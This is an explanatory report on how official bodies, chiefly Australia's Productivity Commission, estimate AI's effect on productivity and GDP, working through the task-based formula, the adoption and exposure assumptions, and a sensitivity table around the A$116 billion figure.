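# Government estimates of AI productivity gains: how they are made, how well they hold up and how they shape policy

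## What does it mean to say that AI will raise a country's productivity?

Productivity is the ratio of what an economy produces to what it uses in production, such as working hours, machines, buildings and software. Over the past few years, official bodies in several countries have estimated how much artificial intelligence (AI) will raise it. The best-known Australian estimate comes from the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), an inquiry report to the federal Treasurer. The Commission, which advises the Australian Government on economic and social questions, thought it likely that AI would raise multifactor productivity by at least 2.3% over ten years. It converted this forecast into a rise of about 4.3% in labour productivity, and then into A$116 billion of gross domestic product (GDP), so all three figures express the same forecast.

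### Three measures of one economy

GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a given period. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Productivity*, a short public guide, explains how statisticians calculate it. They take the value of each industry's output, subtract the value of the goods and services used to produce it, add up the results, and adjust for taxes and subsidies on products.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so it can stand still while GDP grows if people work more hours. In the year to September 2026, Australia's GDP rose by 1.9% but GDP per hour worked rose by only 0.6%, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian National Accounts* (2026). The gap was wider in the year to March, when hours grew by 2.2% and labour productivity by 0.3%, according to Xinhua's *Australia's labor productivity down 0.6 pct in Q1* (2026). "We are working harder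 and longer, but we are not working smarter," the Commission's deputy chair, Alex Robson, wrote of those figures.

Multifactor productivity (MFP), which many economists call total factor productivity, is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Capital here means equipment, buildings and intangible assets such as software.

Suppose an office of ten people produces work worth A$1,000 an hour, and an AI tool then lets eight people do the same work. Output per hour of labour rises by 25%, from A$100 to A$125. The Productivity Commission uses a similar example to show that the effect on MFP depends on whether the workers also need less equipment. Eight programmers may need only eight laptops and four-fifths of the floor space. Every input then falls by a fifth, and MFP also rises by 25%. But eight factory workers may still need the whole factory. Statisticians weight each input by its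 share of costs, and with weights close to Australia's (53% for labour, 47% for capital), the combined input falls by only about 11%. MFP then rises by between 12% and 13%, about half the programmers' gain for the same saving in labour.

GDP is unchanged in either case, since the office still produces A$1,000 an hour. It rises if the firm keeps all ten people and sells more, or if the two who leave find work elsewhere. If their new jobs are as productive as the old ones, the country gains A$200 an hour. If they stay unemployed, labour productivity is higher but GDP is the same. Any national forecast therefore needs an assumption about how the freed hours are used. The Commission held population, working hours and employment at their current levels, so it in effect assumed that all of those hours would still be worked.

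MFP is the harder of the two productivity measures to estimate because it cannot be observed directly. It is the growth in output that growth in measured inputs cannot explain. The Australia Institute's *Productivity is often mistaken for wages. What does it really mean?* objects that economists cannot even describe a unit of "labour-and-capital", and so use an index. That is true, but it matters less for growth rates than for levels, because cost shares are enough to calculate a percentage change. A more practical problem is that the Bureau of Statistics estimates MFP for only 16 market industries, as the Reserve Bank of Australia notes. It leaves out public administration, education and health care, where market prices are mostly missing, so a forecast of MFP for the whole economy cannot be compared with an official series of the same scope.

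### Why 2.3% becomes 4.3%

Economists commonly write the output of an economy as

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is hours worked and A is MFP. The exponent a is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and 1−a is the labour share. In the Commission's calculation they are 0.47 and 0.53. Divide both sides by L and the equation becomes one for labour productivity:

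Y/L = A·(K/L)^a

Output per hour can rise because A rises, or because each hour of work has more capital behind it, which economists call capital deepening. Treasury (2026), a March submission to a parliamentary select committee on productivity, splits Australia's labour productivity growth between these two sources. Capital deepening can account for all of a country's labour productivity growth. Jenny Gordon, an economist at the Productivity Commission, pointed out that it had done so in Australia over the preceding decade, with no contribution from MFP (Gordon 2015).

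Now let A rise by 1% while capital and hours stay put. Output per hour rises by 1%. But the existing capital also earns 1% more than it did, and investments that were not quite worth making now are. Firms go on investing until the return falls back to its old level, and that happens when capital has grown in the same proportion as output. The first extra 1% of capital adds 0.47% to output, which justifies another 0.47% of capital, which adds a further 0.22%, and so on. The rounds add up to

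1 + 0.47 + 0.47² + … = 1/(1 − 0.47) ≈ 1.9

The algebra gives the same answer in one step. If capital keeps pace with output, then K = cY for some constant c. Put this into the first equation, collect the terms in Y, and the result is

Y/L = A^(1/(1−a)) · c^(a/(1−a))

Since c does not change, a 1% rise in A raises output per hour by 1/(1−a) per cent. With a labour share (1−a) of 0.53, that is about 1.9%, so a 2.3% rise in A raises output per hour by 4.3%. The Commission took this conversion from the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose much lower estimate for the United States it was revising. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) builds a national figure from the share of tasks that AI affects and the average saving on each.

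Almost half of the 4.3% therefore depends on investment that firms have not yet made. Some of that investment may come late or not at all. If stronger productivity growth pushes up interest rates, firms will stop investing sooner than the formula assumes, although Treasury expects this effect to be smaller in an open economy like Australia's. A stronger reason for doubt is that, according to Treasury, Australian firms kept demanding high returns before they would invest in the years after the 2008 global financial crisis, even when borrowing was cheap. The 4.3% is the gain after capital has caught up, which may take more than ten years. Where foreign investors fund the new capital, part of the extra GDP leaves the country as their return.

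### Levels, growth rates and sums

A gain of 4.3% over ten years is a level effect, a lasting rise in the size of the economy. Growth runs about 0.4 of a percentage point a year faster while businesses take up the technology, then returns to its former rate. A growth effect would be a lasting rise in the growth rate. The two would look the same for the first ten years, but after forty years the level effect would still be worth 4.3%, while an extra 0.4 of a point every year would have compounded to about 18%. The Productivity Commission estimated a level effect. It added that AI might also raise growth permanently by speeding up scientific research, but did not quantify that possibility.

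The forecast also compares a future Australia that uses AI with an imagined one that gets nothing from it, not with Australia today. It could therefore be right even if labour productivity fell over the decade for other reasons. This makes such forecasts hard to confirm or refute.

Dollar figures can also be ambiguous, because they may refer to the extra output in one year or the total over several years. If an economy that produces A$1,000 billion a year gains 4.3% in ten equal yearly steps, it produces A$43 billion more in the tenth year than it otherwise would have. The extra output over all ten years adds up to about A$237 billion, five and a half times as much. The Commission wrote of an extra A$116 billion "over the next decade", which sounds like a ten-year total, but that is about 4.3% of one year's Australian GDP, so it is an annual gain.

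### Who produces official estimates

The Productivity Commission is independent by law and publishes its work, but the government chooses its questions. Treasurer Jim Chalmers requested the inquiry in December 2024 as one of five on the government's productivity agenda. Under the terms of reference in *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the commission should provide numbers where possible, including for long-run effects on GDP. The commission's job is to recommend reforms, so its estimates help show which questions deserve attention, and no budget is based on them.

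A treasury or finance ministry, by contrast, is part of the government, and its growth forecasts are used to forecast tax revenue. If it is too optimistic about AI, the government plans to spend revenue it never receives. Australia's Treasury calls itself the government's lead economic adviser, and every few years it projects the economy and the budget forty years ahead. It makes these projections with little independence from ministers. In the foreword to Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2026* (2026), the Treasurer writes that the country is "better placed, better prepared" than most, with a better plan, and the executive summary repeats this almost word for word.

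A finance minister who writes the economic forecast can balance a budget by assuming faster growth, so some countries give the job to an official budget watchdog that is independent of the minister. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility produces the forecasts on which the government bases its budget. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office works for Congress and makes its own forecasts. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office estimates what policies will cost but relies on the Treasury's economic forecasts.

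Central banks set interest rates independently of the government in most rich countries, and they forecast productivity because it limits how fast wages and spending can grow without raising inflation. Their forecasts cover only a few years, so a gain from AI that builds over a decade makes little difference to them. In May 2026, for example, the Reserve Bank of Australia expected no productivity growth in the year to June and 0.2% in the year to December, Xinhua reported.

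The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, answer to their member governments collectively. Much of their work on AI consists of research papers by named staff, who do not speak for the members. These papers are useful mainly for comparing countries by a common method. The Commission drew on estimates from both organisations.

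### Why governments look to AI now

Australia's labour productivity growth has been slowing for a long time. Treasury puts it at 2.4% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, 1.2% in the 1980s and 2.3% in the 1990s, a decade of economic reform and new information technology. It then fell to 1.4% in the 2000s and 1.1% in the 2010s, the weakest decade of the six. The present decade has started worse. GDP per hour worked fell by 3.6% in 2022–23, as the pandemic's distortions unwound, and fell slightly again in each of the next two years. It rose by 0.5% in 2025–26, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian System of National Accounts, 2025-26 financial year* (2026).

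Productivity growth has slowed in other rich countries too, so Australian policy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Treasury attributes the slowdown partly to weak business investment since the financial crisis, less competition, and a slower spread of new methods from leading firms to the rest. It also points to workers moving into services, which reduced productivity growth by about 0.14 percentage points a year over three decades. Part of that effect may be measurement error, because statisticians struggle to value better care or better teaching.

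Productivity matters to a treasury for the budget as much as for living standards. Higher productivity raises revenue without higher tax rates, and Treasury estimates that it accounted for around 70% of the growth in real national income over the past thirty years. The other sources of growth are weakening. The *Intergenerational Report 2026* projects average GDP growth of 2% a year over the next forty years, compared with 3% over the last forty, mainly because the population will age and grow more slowly. It puts AI first among the five changes expected to shape the economy.

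AI appeals partly because much of what it can do is office and service work, where productivity has been hard to raise. It also suits a country like Australia, which mostly adopts technology from abroad. Treasury notes that only one or two per cent of Australian businesses operate at the global frontier, and that the others improve mainly by adopting what the leaders already do. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all took years to raise productivity, because firms had to buy equipment and reorganise around it. Treasury expects a lag with AI too, but thinks it may be shorter because most firms can buy AI as a service. It calls the possible gain "potentially very significant, but uncertain".

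Even a modest forecast looks large compared with recent productivity growth. Australia's MFP fell by 0.5% in 2024–25 and had grown by an average of only 0.4% a year over twenty years (Partis, 2026, *Australia’s multifactor productivity fell in 2024–25, PC analysis finds*). The Commission's 2.3% is about 0.23 of a percentage point a year, more than half of that average.

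## How do economists turn AI's effect on tasks into a national figure?

The Productivity Commission's 2.3% and Acemoglu's figure for the United States are both task-based estimates, calculated by multiplying the share of work that AI will affect by the average gain on that work. Other teams have used the same method with different inputs, and some of their estimates are more than ten times Acemoglu's.

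### From US$1,000 of output to 0.53%

The formula has four inputs. Exposure is the share of tasks that AI could technically do or speed up. The adoption rate is the share of those exposed tasks on which firms will use AI within the period. The labour saving is the average cut in the labour needed for each of those tasks. The fourth input is the labour share of the affected work.

Take US$1,000 of American output. On Acemoglu's inputs, as the Productivity Commission sets them out, exposed tasks account for 20% of it, or US$200. Firms will find AI profitable on 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves US$46. Workers' pay makes up 53.5% of that, about US$24.60, and AI saves 21.5% of the pay, about US$5.30. The country can then produce the same US$1,000 with US$5.30 less labour:

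0.20 × 0.23 × 0.535 × 0.215 ≈ 0.0053

MFP therefore rises by 0.53% over ten years, or about 0.05 of a percentage point a year. The Commission gets the same result by multiplying the numbers in pairs. AI affects 4.6% of economic activity (20% × 23%) and raises MFP in that activity by 11.5% (21.5% × 53.5%). Multiplying 4.6% by 11.5% gives 0.53%.

Other versions of this estimate are also below 1%. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the April 2024 working paper gave 0.71%, or about 0.55% after an allowance for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, shows 0.66% because it leaves out that allowance.

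### Hulten's theorem

A few multiplications can stand in for a whole economy because of a theorem that the American economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It covers small improvements in productivity. When one activity becomes more productive, national MFP rises by the gain in that activity times the activity's share of GDP. With many activities, the effects add up:

ΔMFP ≈ s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃ + …

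Economists multiply each activity's percentage gain (g) by its share of GDP (s) to get its contribution to the gain in national MFP. A 10% gain in any activity that makes up 5% of GDP raises national MFP by 0.5%.

Economists can estimate the gain without knowing where the freed workers go next. In a competitive market, workers earn roughly what they add to output, and would earn about the same in their next best job. Labour that cost US$5.30 in its old use will therefore produce about US$5.30 of something else.

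This reasoning holds only if markets work well and, as in the earlier office example, freed workers find equally productive jobs. Firms with little competition may keep the saving as profit instead of cutting prices and selling more. The Commission says actual gains could fall short if competition is weak, workers move into less productive industries or uptake is slow.

The theorem also covers only AI's effect on existing work. Acemoglu says the formula holds so long as AI acts by making tasks cheaper or workers better at them. The formula leaves out new products and faster scientific discovery, so a task-based estimate could be right about office work and still miss a large part of what AI does.

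The theorem is also exact only for small changes. Suppose a task accounts for 10% of all costs and AI halves the cost of doing it. Multiplying that 10% share by the 50% cost saving gives a gain of 5%, but multiplying it by the 100% rise in productivity at the task gives 10%. The right answer depends on how far firms can use the cheaper task in place of other work. Output rises by 5.3% if every product needs a fixed amount of the task, and by 7.2% if firms keep spending a tenth of their budgets on it and so get twice as much of it. With Acemoglu's inputs, the choice moves the result only from 0.53% to about 0.6%, but it matters a great deal for the largest recent estimates.

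### Exposure

The 20% figure draws on *GPTs are GPTs*, a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues that first appeared in 2023. Their test was whether AI could halve the time a task takes without reducing quality, according to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which compares exposure across countries. Human raters and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, applied the test to each occupation's tasks, and the researchers averaged the results.

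These ratings are judgements about job descriptions from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and nobody had to do the tasks with AI to produce them. Critics question the step from single tasks to whole occupations and point out that people's actual use of AI differs from what the ratings predict. The test also fits poorly with the rest of the formula, because raters looked for tasks on which AI could save half the time, but Acemoglu then applies a saving of 21.5%.

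The estimate also depends on how the definition is worded. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites the same work by Eloundou and colleagues as finding that language models could at least partly automate about 50% of tasks. An economist who counts partial automation can therefore start from a figure two and a half times Acemoglu's while agreeing with him about the technology.

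### The adoption rate

A task may be exposed to AI but not worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), illustrate this with a small bakery. Its five bakers each earn US$48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera and a trained model could do the checking, but the labour saved would be worth US$14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost.

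The team made the same comparison for the whole American economy outside farming. They went through the O\*NET database by hand and picked out 420 tasks that computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, might do. They asked people who knew each job how accurate the work had to be, and used the answers to estimate the cost of a system that accurate. They put engineering at US$1.765 million at the start and about US$243,000 a year for maintenance, then added data and computing at the prices of the time. Finally, they compared the system's cost over five years with the cost of the workers, using 2022 wages.

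Automation was worth its cost for tasks that made up 23% of the wages in question if each firm had to build its own system, and 88% if a single system could serve every firm in the country. With separate systems, cheaper engineering, cheaper data or lower standards of accuracy on its own raised the share from 23% to at most 33%. Even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share reached only 49%. The cost per firm therefore depends far more on how many firms share a system than on the price of any one component.

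Acemoglu used the 23% as the share of all exposed tasks on which AI would be profitable over ten years, though Svanberg and colleagues had calculated it only for vision tasks, at the costs of the early 2020s, and expected it to rise. If systems became 50% cheaper each year, half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026; if they became only 10% cheaper each year, less than half would be worth automating even by 2042. Vision tasks also account for only 1.6% of pay in American non-farm businesses, while Acemoglu applied the rate to a fifth of the economy, including much work with language. Svanberg and colleagues noted that language models transfer between settings much better than vision models do.

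The estimate also combines figures for two different uses of AI. *Beyond AI Exposure* models systems that replace the worker at a task entirely, but Acemoglu's saving of 21.5% comes from trials in which AI helped people who went on doing the work. A consistent estimate would use either a larger saving, because full replacement saves more labour per task, or a higher adoption rate, because help is usually cheaper to provide.

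Several of the same researchers have since allowed for partial automation in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), where each firm chooses how accurate a system to buy and leaves the remaining work to people. Accuracy becomes very expensive near perfection, so a firm that builds its own system usually does best to settle for less. At that scale, automation was cost-effective for tasks that made up only 10.8% of the wages for vision tasks, and most of that was partial automation. The share rose to 96.7% when firms in a single narrow industry group shared a system, and to 99.6% when the whole economy shared one, nearly all of it full automation.

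Replacing the 23% in Acemoglu's formula with these two extremes gives 0.25% and 2.3%. The adoption rate therefore depends mostly on what economists assume about how firms will get their AI. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that shared systems would spread quickly, because vendors must win over customers one at a time and firms are reluctant to hand over their data. General-purpose chatbots have weakened that objection, since a few companies build them and sell them widely. The Productivity Commission used a higher rate partly for this reason.

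### The saving on each task

Acemoglu's starting point for the labour saving was 27%, the average from two early experiments, one with call-centre workers and one with people doing writing tasks. Work of this kind suits AI well, because success is fairly easy to recognise. For tasks where the right answer depends more on context and is harder to check, Acemoglu assumed a saving of only 7%. Such tasks make up 27.4% of the exposed work, so the average is

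0.726 × 27% + 0.274 × 7% ≈ 21.5%

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) points out that this allowance implies diminishing returns as AI moves from easy tasks to harder ones. The allowance also makes the estimate sensitive to technical progress. If a model handled the hard tasks as well as the easy ones, the full 27% would apply again and the national figure would rise by a quarter.

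The last step, multiplying by the labour share, assumes that AI saves labour but no capital. That assumption fits the factory workers in the earlier example but not the programmers. If AI saves both, a 21.5% saving counts in full towards MFP, and Acemoglu's result rises from 0.53% to about 1%.

### Why the estimates differ

The Commission collected several estimates made by this method. To make them comparable, it multiplied annual growth rates by ten and calculated some of the inputs itself. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel produced the highest estimate, which was for the United States. Antonin Bergeaud produced one for the European Union. Francesco Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD covered several rich countries, but the Commission quotes only their estimate for Canada. Florian Misch and colleagues at the IMF studied Europe.

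| Estimate | Region | Share of activity using AI | MFP gain on that activity | Total MFP gain (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 4.6% | 11.5% | 0.53% in ten years |
| Misch and colleagues | European Union | not given | not given | 1.1% in five years |
| Bergeaud | European Union | 17.2% | 16.8% | 2.9% in ten years (1.3–4.5%) |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Canada | 19% | 30% | 5.7% in ten years (2.3–7.5%) |
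| Aghion and Bunel | United States | 30% | 22.8% | 6.8% in ten years (0.7–12.4%) |

The estimates differ mostly because they use different figures for the share of activity that uses AI. If Acemoglu had used Aghion and Bunel's share of 30% and changed nothing else, his estimate would have been about 3.5%. If he had kept his own share of 4.6% and used their gain of 22.8%, it would have been only about 1%.

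The MIT Stone Center breaks this gap down further. Aghion and Bunel put exposure at 60%, three times Acemoglu's figure, and adoption at 50%, about twice his. Their saving of 40% is one and a half times the 27% that Acemoglu used before allowing for hard tasks, and the labour shares are almost the same. Exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap and adoption for another third. The 50% adoption rate assumes that computing costs will keep falling by about 22% a year, so the two sides disagree on adoption mainly about whether to assume that the cost of AI falls over the forecast decade. Holding the cost constant seems hard to defend.

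The gain per task matters more in the estimate for Canada than in Bergeaud's. Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI saves capital as well as labour, so they do not multiply the saving by the labour share. Applying a labour share of 57% would reduce their 5.7% to about 3.2%.

Misch and colleagues kept Acemoglu's adoption rate of 23%. Their estimate of 1.1% is still twice his, so their other inputs must be higher, and they expect the gain to arrive in five years instead of ten. Both estimates are small, but because they share an adoption rate, they are weaker evidence that the gains will be small than two independent estimates would be.

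Aghion and Bunel's headline figure is 6.8%, but their range in the table runs from 0.7% to 12.4%, so its lower end is close to the estimate they were criticising.

### Newer inputs

Researchers have begun to replace the savings from the early experiments with results from newer models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked without AI or with one of 13 models. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute of work, and each year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by about 8%. Extended to the middle of the coming decade, these results imply that a worker with AI would be 175% more productive than one without it. The paper puts this number into Acemoglu's formula:

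0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9%

A gain of 20% is almost forty times Acemoglu's, but much of the difference comes from how the calculation is done, not from better models. The calculation has no adoption rate, so it assumes that firms will use AI on every exposed task. Applying Acemoglu's adoption rate of 23% would reduce the 20% to 4.6%. The calculation also uses a productivity gain when it should use a cost saving. A worker who is 175% more productive needs 64% less time for the same work, and using that saving reduces the 20% to about 7%, even if firms use AI on every exposed task. Allowing for the size of the change, as in the example of the task whose cost halves, raises the 7% to between 8% and 12%.

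The starting figure of 81% is also on the high side. It compares the extra earnings with a baseline from a statistical model that adjusts for profession and task. In the unadjusted comparison, people earned US$0.98 a minute without AI and US$1.47 with it, a gain of 50%. The experiment gives good reason to think that Acemoglu's 27% is out of date, but the national figure of 20% derived from it is much less certain.

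A 2026 paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, hosted on the AI company Anthropic's website, handles large gains more carefully. It measures the gain on each task as the fall in the logarithm of its cost, so a large gain comes out the same whether it is expressed as a cost saving or as a rise in productivity. The paper offers three scenarios for the six years to 2030, which the MIT Stone Center presents alongside the earlier estimates.

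| Scenario | Tasks affected | Share of cases in which firms use AI | Fall in cost per case | MFP gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's original inputs. The extreme one gives a gain nineteen times as large, although no single input is more than three times as high. Errors compound in the same way, so a forecaster who is somewhat too optimistic or too pessimistic about every input will be far off in the result.

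Acemoglu has also revised part of his assessment. In remarks to the Washington Post, reproduced by MIT News, he described "an acceleration" in late 2025 and early 2026 and said that AI agents had become much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, he conceded in an October 2026 interview that such agents had arrived faster than expected but maintained that firms were still slow to use them in production. These remarks support higher values for exposure and savings in the formula, though slow adoption would still limit the gains.

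### Methods that do not start from tasks

Some economists avoid the four inputs by comparing AI with earlier technologies. Aghion and Bunel did this alongside their task-based estimate, and calculated that MFP would be 8% to 13% higher after ten years if AI raised productivity as much as past technological revolutions such as electricity and computers did. This method captures effects that a task-based estimate leaves out, including those of new products and reorganised firms, because the historical record already contains them.

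The weakness of comparing AI with past technologies is that there are very few cases, and economists choose them knowing how they turned out, leaving out the technologies that disappointed. The result also depends on which decade they use for the comparison. If they use the best years of electricity and computers, they assume that AI is already past the slow start that both had.

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of the investment bank Goldman Sachs started from labour costs. They added up the direct savings on labour, a productivity boost for workers who keep their jobs, and the effect of displaced workers moving into new ones. In 2023 they estimated that AI would raise labour productivity in the United States by 15% over ten years, with a range from 3% to 30%. This isn't directly comparable with Aghion and Bunel's 6.8%, which is for MFP. The Commission notes that MFP gains may be only half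 to two-thirds as large as gains in labour productivity, which would put the Goldman Sachs estimate between 7.5% and 10% in MFP terms. Part of the Goldman Sachs estimate depends on displaced workers finding new jobs, and task-based estimates make a similar assumption less explicitly.

The consulting firm McKinsey listed business uses for AI in each industry and estimated from them that AI would raise American labour productivity by 3% to 7%. Such a list is concrete, but it covers only the uses its compilers thought of and usually describes projects that succeed.

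Economy-wide simulation models represent industries, households, government and trade as a system of equations, and calculate how prices, wages, investment and jobs would adjust to a change. The accounting and consulting firm EY used one for Australia in August 2026. EY's *The economic upside of Artificial Intelligence for Australia* estimates the gain in GDP by 2036 at A$95 billion to A$116 billion, or 2.6% to 3.2%, with 36,000 to 44,000 additional full-time jobs. Construction, wholesale trade and retail would gain the most workers, while agriculture and mining may lose some.

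EY assumed the productivity gain behind these results rather than deriving it from the model. It used a 2.2% rise in MFP, which it describes as broadly consistent with the Productivity Commission's analysis, and then varied that figure by 10% in each direction. The published range therefore covers only small errors in the assumption, although task-based estimates differ from one another by a factor of more than ten. The upper figure of A$116 billion matches the Commission's but does not confirm it, because EY used a similar input and the two amounts are shares of different economies. EY's is 3.2% of a larger future economy, while the Commission's is 4.3% of the present one.

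EY's simulation suggests that by 2036 Australian firms would have made less than a third of the investment needed for the Commission's 4.3% gain in labour productivity. At the upper end of EY's results, MFP accounts for 2.4 of the 3.2 percentage points of extra GDP and additional jobs account for about 0.2, which leaves roughly 0.6 for extra capital. In the Commission's conversion from MFP to labour productivity, extra capital accounts for 2 points.

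## How did the Australian Productivity Commission reach A$116 billion?

The Productivity Commission took Acemoglu's calculation for the United States, changed two of its inputs and applied the result to Australian GDP. It raised the adoption rate from 23% to 70% and assumed that AI would often save equipment and office space as well as labour. Those two changes raise the estimated productivity gain from 0.53% to 2.3%. The derivation fills about five pages of an appendix, and the Commission called the conversion into labour productivity and dollars a "back of the envelope" estimate.

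### From A$1,000 of output to A$116 billion

Take A$1,000 of Australian output. The Productivity Commission kept exposure at 20%, so AI could help with the work behind A$200 of it. Using AI pays on 70% of that work, which leaves A$140. The Commission then split the A$140 into two equal parts. In one part, AI saves only labour. Workers' pay makes up 53% of that A$70, about A$37, and AI saves 21.5% of the pay, about A$8. In the other part, AI saves labour and capital together, so the 21.5% applies to the whole A$70 and the saving is about A$15. The country can then produce the same A$1,000 with A$23 less labour and capital:

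0.20 × 0.70 × (½ × 0.53 × 0.215 + ½ × 0.215) ≈ 0.023

The part in brackets, the average MFP gain on the work that AI affects, comes to 16.4%. Multiplying this by the 14% of activity that uses AI gives the 2.3%. Acemoglu's equivalent of the 16.4% was 11.5%.

Dividing 2.3% by the labour share of 0.53 adds the effect of the investment that follows and gives a 4.3% rise in labour productivity. If hours worked stay constant, GDP rises by the same percentage. The Productivity Commission's interim report of August 2025 puts GDP in 2023–24 at A$2.67 trillion, so the increase is about A$116 billion, or more than A$4,000 per Australian.

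Only the labour share and GDP figures are Australian. The exposure and adoption figures come from studies of American jobs, and the 21.5% comes from early experiments in other countries. The Commission noted that a country's mix of industries affects its gain from AI, but it did not adjust for Australia's mix.

### Why 70%?

The Productivity Commission gave three reasons for tripling the adoption rate. Computing is getting cheaper, firms can share a system instead of each building its own, and language models suit a wider range of work than the vision systems on which the 23% was based. The Commission assumed that half of all adoption would involve custom systems and half prebuilt products. It used a rate of 50% from Aghion and Bunel for custom systems and 90% for prebuilt products, slightly above the 88% that Svanberg and colleagues had calculated for a single system serving the whole American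 economy. Averaging the two rates gives an overall adoption rate of 70%.

The 50% figure has the weaker support. It relies on costs falling by 22% a year, which would cut the price of a system to about a twelfth of the original after ten years. The Commission describes this as a fall in computing costs, but in Svanberg and colleagues' study, only 49% of vision work was worth automating even with free computing, free data and a small engineering team. To reach 50%, engineering has to become much cheaper too. AI that writes code may well make it cheaper, but the Commission does not argue this in its appendix.

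The 90% depends on how many customers share a product. Australia is a much smaller market than the United States, so a tool that needs local knowledge, such as Australian tax law, has fewer buyers to cover its cost. The Productivity Institute's *The technical feasibility versus the economics of artificial intelligence* estimates that shared services could make more than 80% of vision tasks worth automating, but calls that outcome "highly speculative". In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the researchers behind the 88% expected automation to slow after a first burst, until costs fell sharply or someone found a new business model. Subscription chatbots look very much like such a model.

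The price of chatbots also supports the Commission's case. A premium subscription cost about A$40 a month when the Commission wrote. The Commission calculated that each 1% rise in the average Australian worker's productivity is worth about A$150 a month, so a subscription pays for itself if it raises productivity by 0.27%. If AI saves 21.5% of the time on a task, a worker needs to use it on only about half an hour's work a week to reach that gain, which makes 70% look low.

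The subscription is seldom the only cost, though. According to an earlier Productivity Commission research paper, *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), firms can spend many times as much on training, management and new processes as on the technology. If these other costs were ten times the subscription, a worker would have to use AI on about five hours' work a week before the firm broke even. That is feasible for many office workers but not for many people in other jobs.

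The Commission also assumes that within ten years firms will be using AI in all of the 70% of cases where it would be profitable. It lists slow uptake as a risk but does not lower its estimate to account for it. If firms took up only half of the profitable uses in that time, the estimate would fall from A$116 billion to A$58 billion.

Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, argued for a deduction of this kind in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, their response to the interim report. They cited research in which failure rates of 80% were common for data science projects, and an MIT study in which 95% of organisations had earned no return on generative AI. These results describe early projects, and a firm whose own system fails can still buy a product that works, so the objection applies mainly to the custom half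 of the estimate. Even if every custom system failed, prebuilt products alone would give an adoption rate of 45% and a gain of about A$75 billion.

### Does AI save capital as well as labour?

Acemoglu assumed that AI saves only labour, while Filippucci and colleagues assumed that it always saves capital too. The Productivity Commission split tasks evenly between the two assumptions, calling this "a conservative middle-ground". It thought joint savings were more likely, especially from language models, but chose the split without data on how many tasks belong in each half. Its January 2024 research paper had drawn the same distinction in general terms, without giving proportions.

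The estimate depends heavily on how often the Commission assumes AI saves capital as well as labour, because it later divides by the labour share. Where AI saves only labour, the Commission first multiplies the saving by the labour share, 53%, and then divides by it, so the labour share cancels out. If all savings were of this kind, labour productivity would rise by 14% × 21.5%, or 3.0%. Where AI saves capital too, the Commission only divides by 53%, and the same 3.0% becomes 5.7%. The published 4.3% is the average of the two. In dollars, the gain would be A$80 billion if AI saved only labour and A$152 billion if it always saved both.

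Firms probably save on capital more slowly than on labour. A firm that needs eight programmers instead of ten can stop buying the extra laptops at once, but it may pay rent on the empty desks until the lease ends. The formula also never subtracts AI's running costs from the gain. It uses costs only to determine whether firms will adopt AI. At A$40 a month for every worker, these costs would be about 6% of the gain, or A$7 billion a year.

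The Commission kept the 21.5% saving unchanged, calling it conservative but reasonable because Filippucci and colleagues had reached a similar average from a wider set of studies. It also acknowledged that most of the evidence came from earlier AI models, and cited a 2025 experiment in which newer models improved the quality of complex legal work and older ones had not. If AI saved 27% on every task, as in Acemoglu's calculation before he allowed for hard tasks, the gain would be A$146 billion.

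To check its result, the Commission cited a 2024 American survey that suggested AI was already saving 1.4% of working hours, or about half an hour in a 38-hour week. The Commission's own inputs imply a saving of 3.0% of labour by the middle of the 2030s, or a little over an hour a week. For the forecast to be right, the time savings that Americans reported in 2024 must roughly double over a decade, and people must use the extra time productively. Doubling is a modest requirement for a technology that has improved so quickly, but it is less safe to assume that people will use the time productively.

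### How much each input matters

The Commission gave no range for its estimate. The table shows how the estimate changes when one input changes and every other step stays the same. The Commission published only the figures in the first row, and the other rows are recalculations.

| Inputs | MFP gain | Labour productivity gain | Extra GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's own | 2.3% | 4.3% | A$116 billion |
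| Acemoglu's adoption rate of 23% | 0.8% | 1.4% | A$38 billion |
| Custom systems only (50% adoption) | 1.6% | 3.1% | A$83 billion |
| Prebuilt products only (90% adoption) | 3.0% | 5.6% | A$149 billion |
| AI saves only labour | 1.6% | 3.0% | A$80 billion |
| AI always saves labour and capital | 3.0% | 5.7% | A$152 billion |
| 27% saving on every task | 2.9% | 5.5% | A$146 billion |
| Exposure doubled to 40% | 4.6% | 8.7% | A$232 billion |
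| Acemoglu's inputs throughout | 0.5% | 1.0% | A$27 billion |

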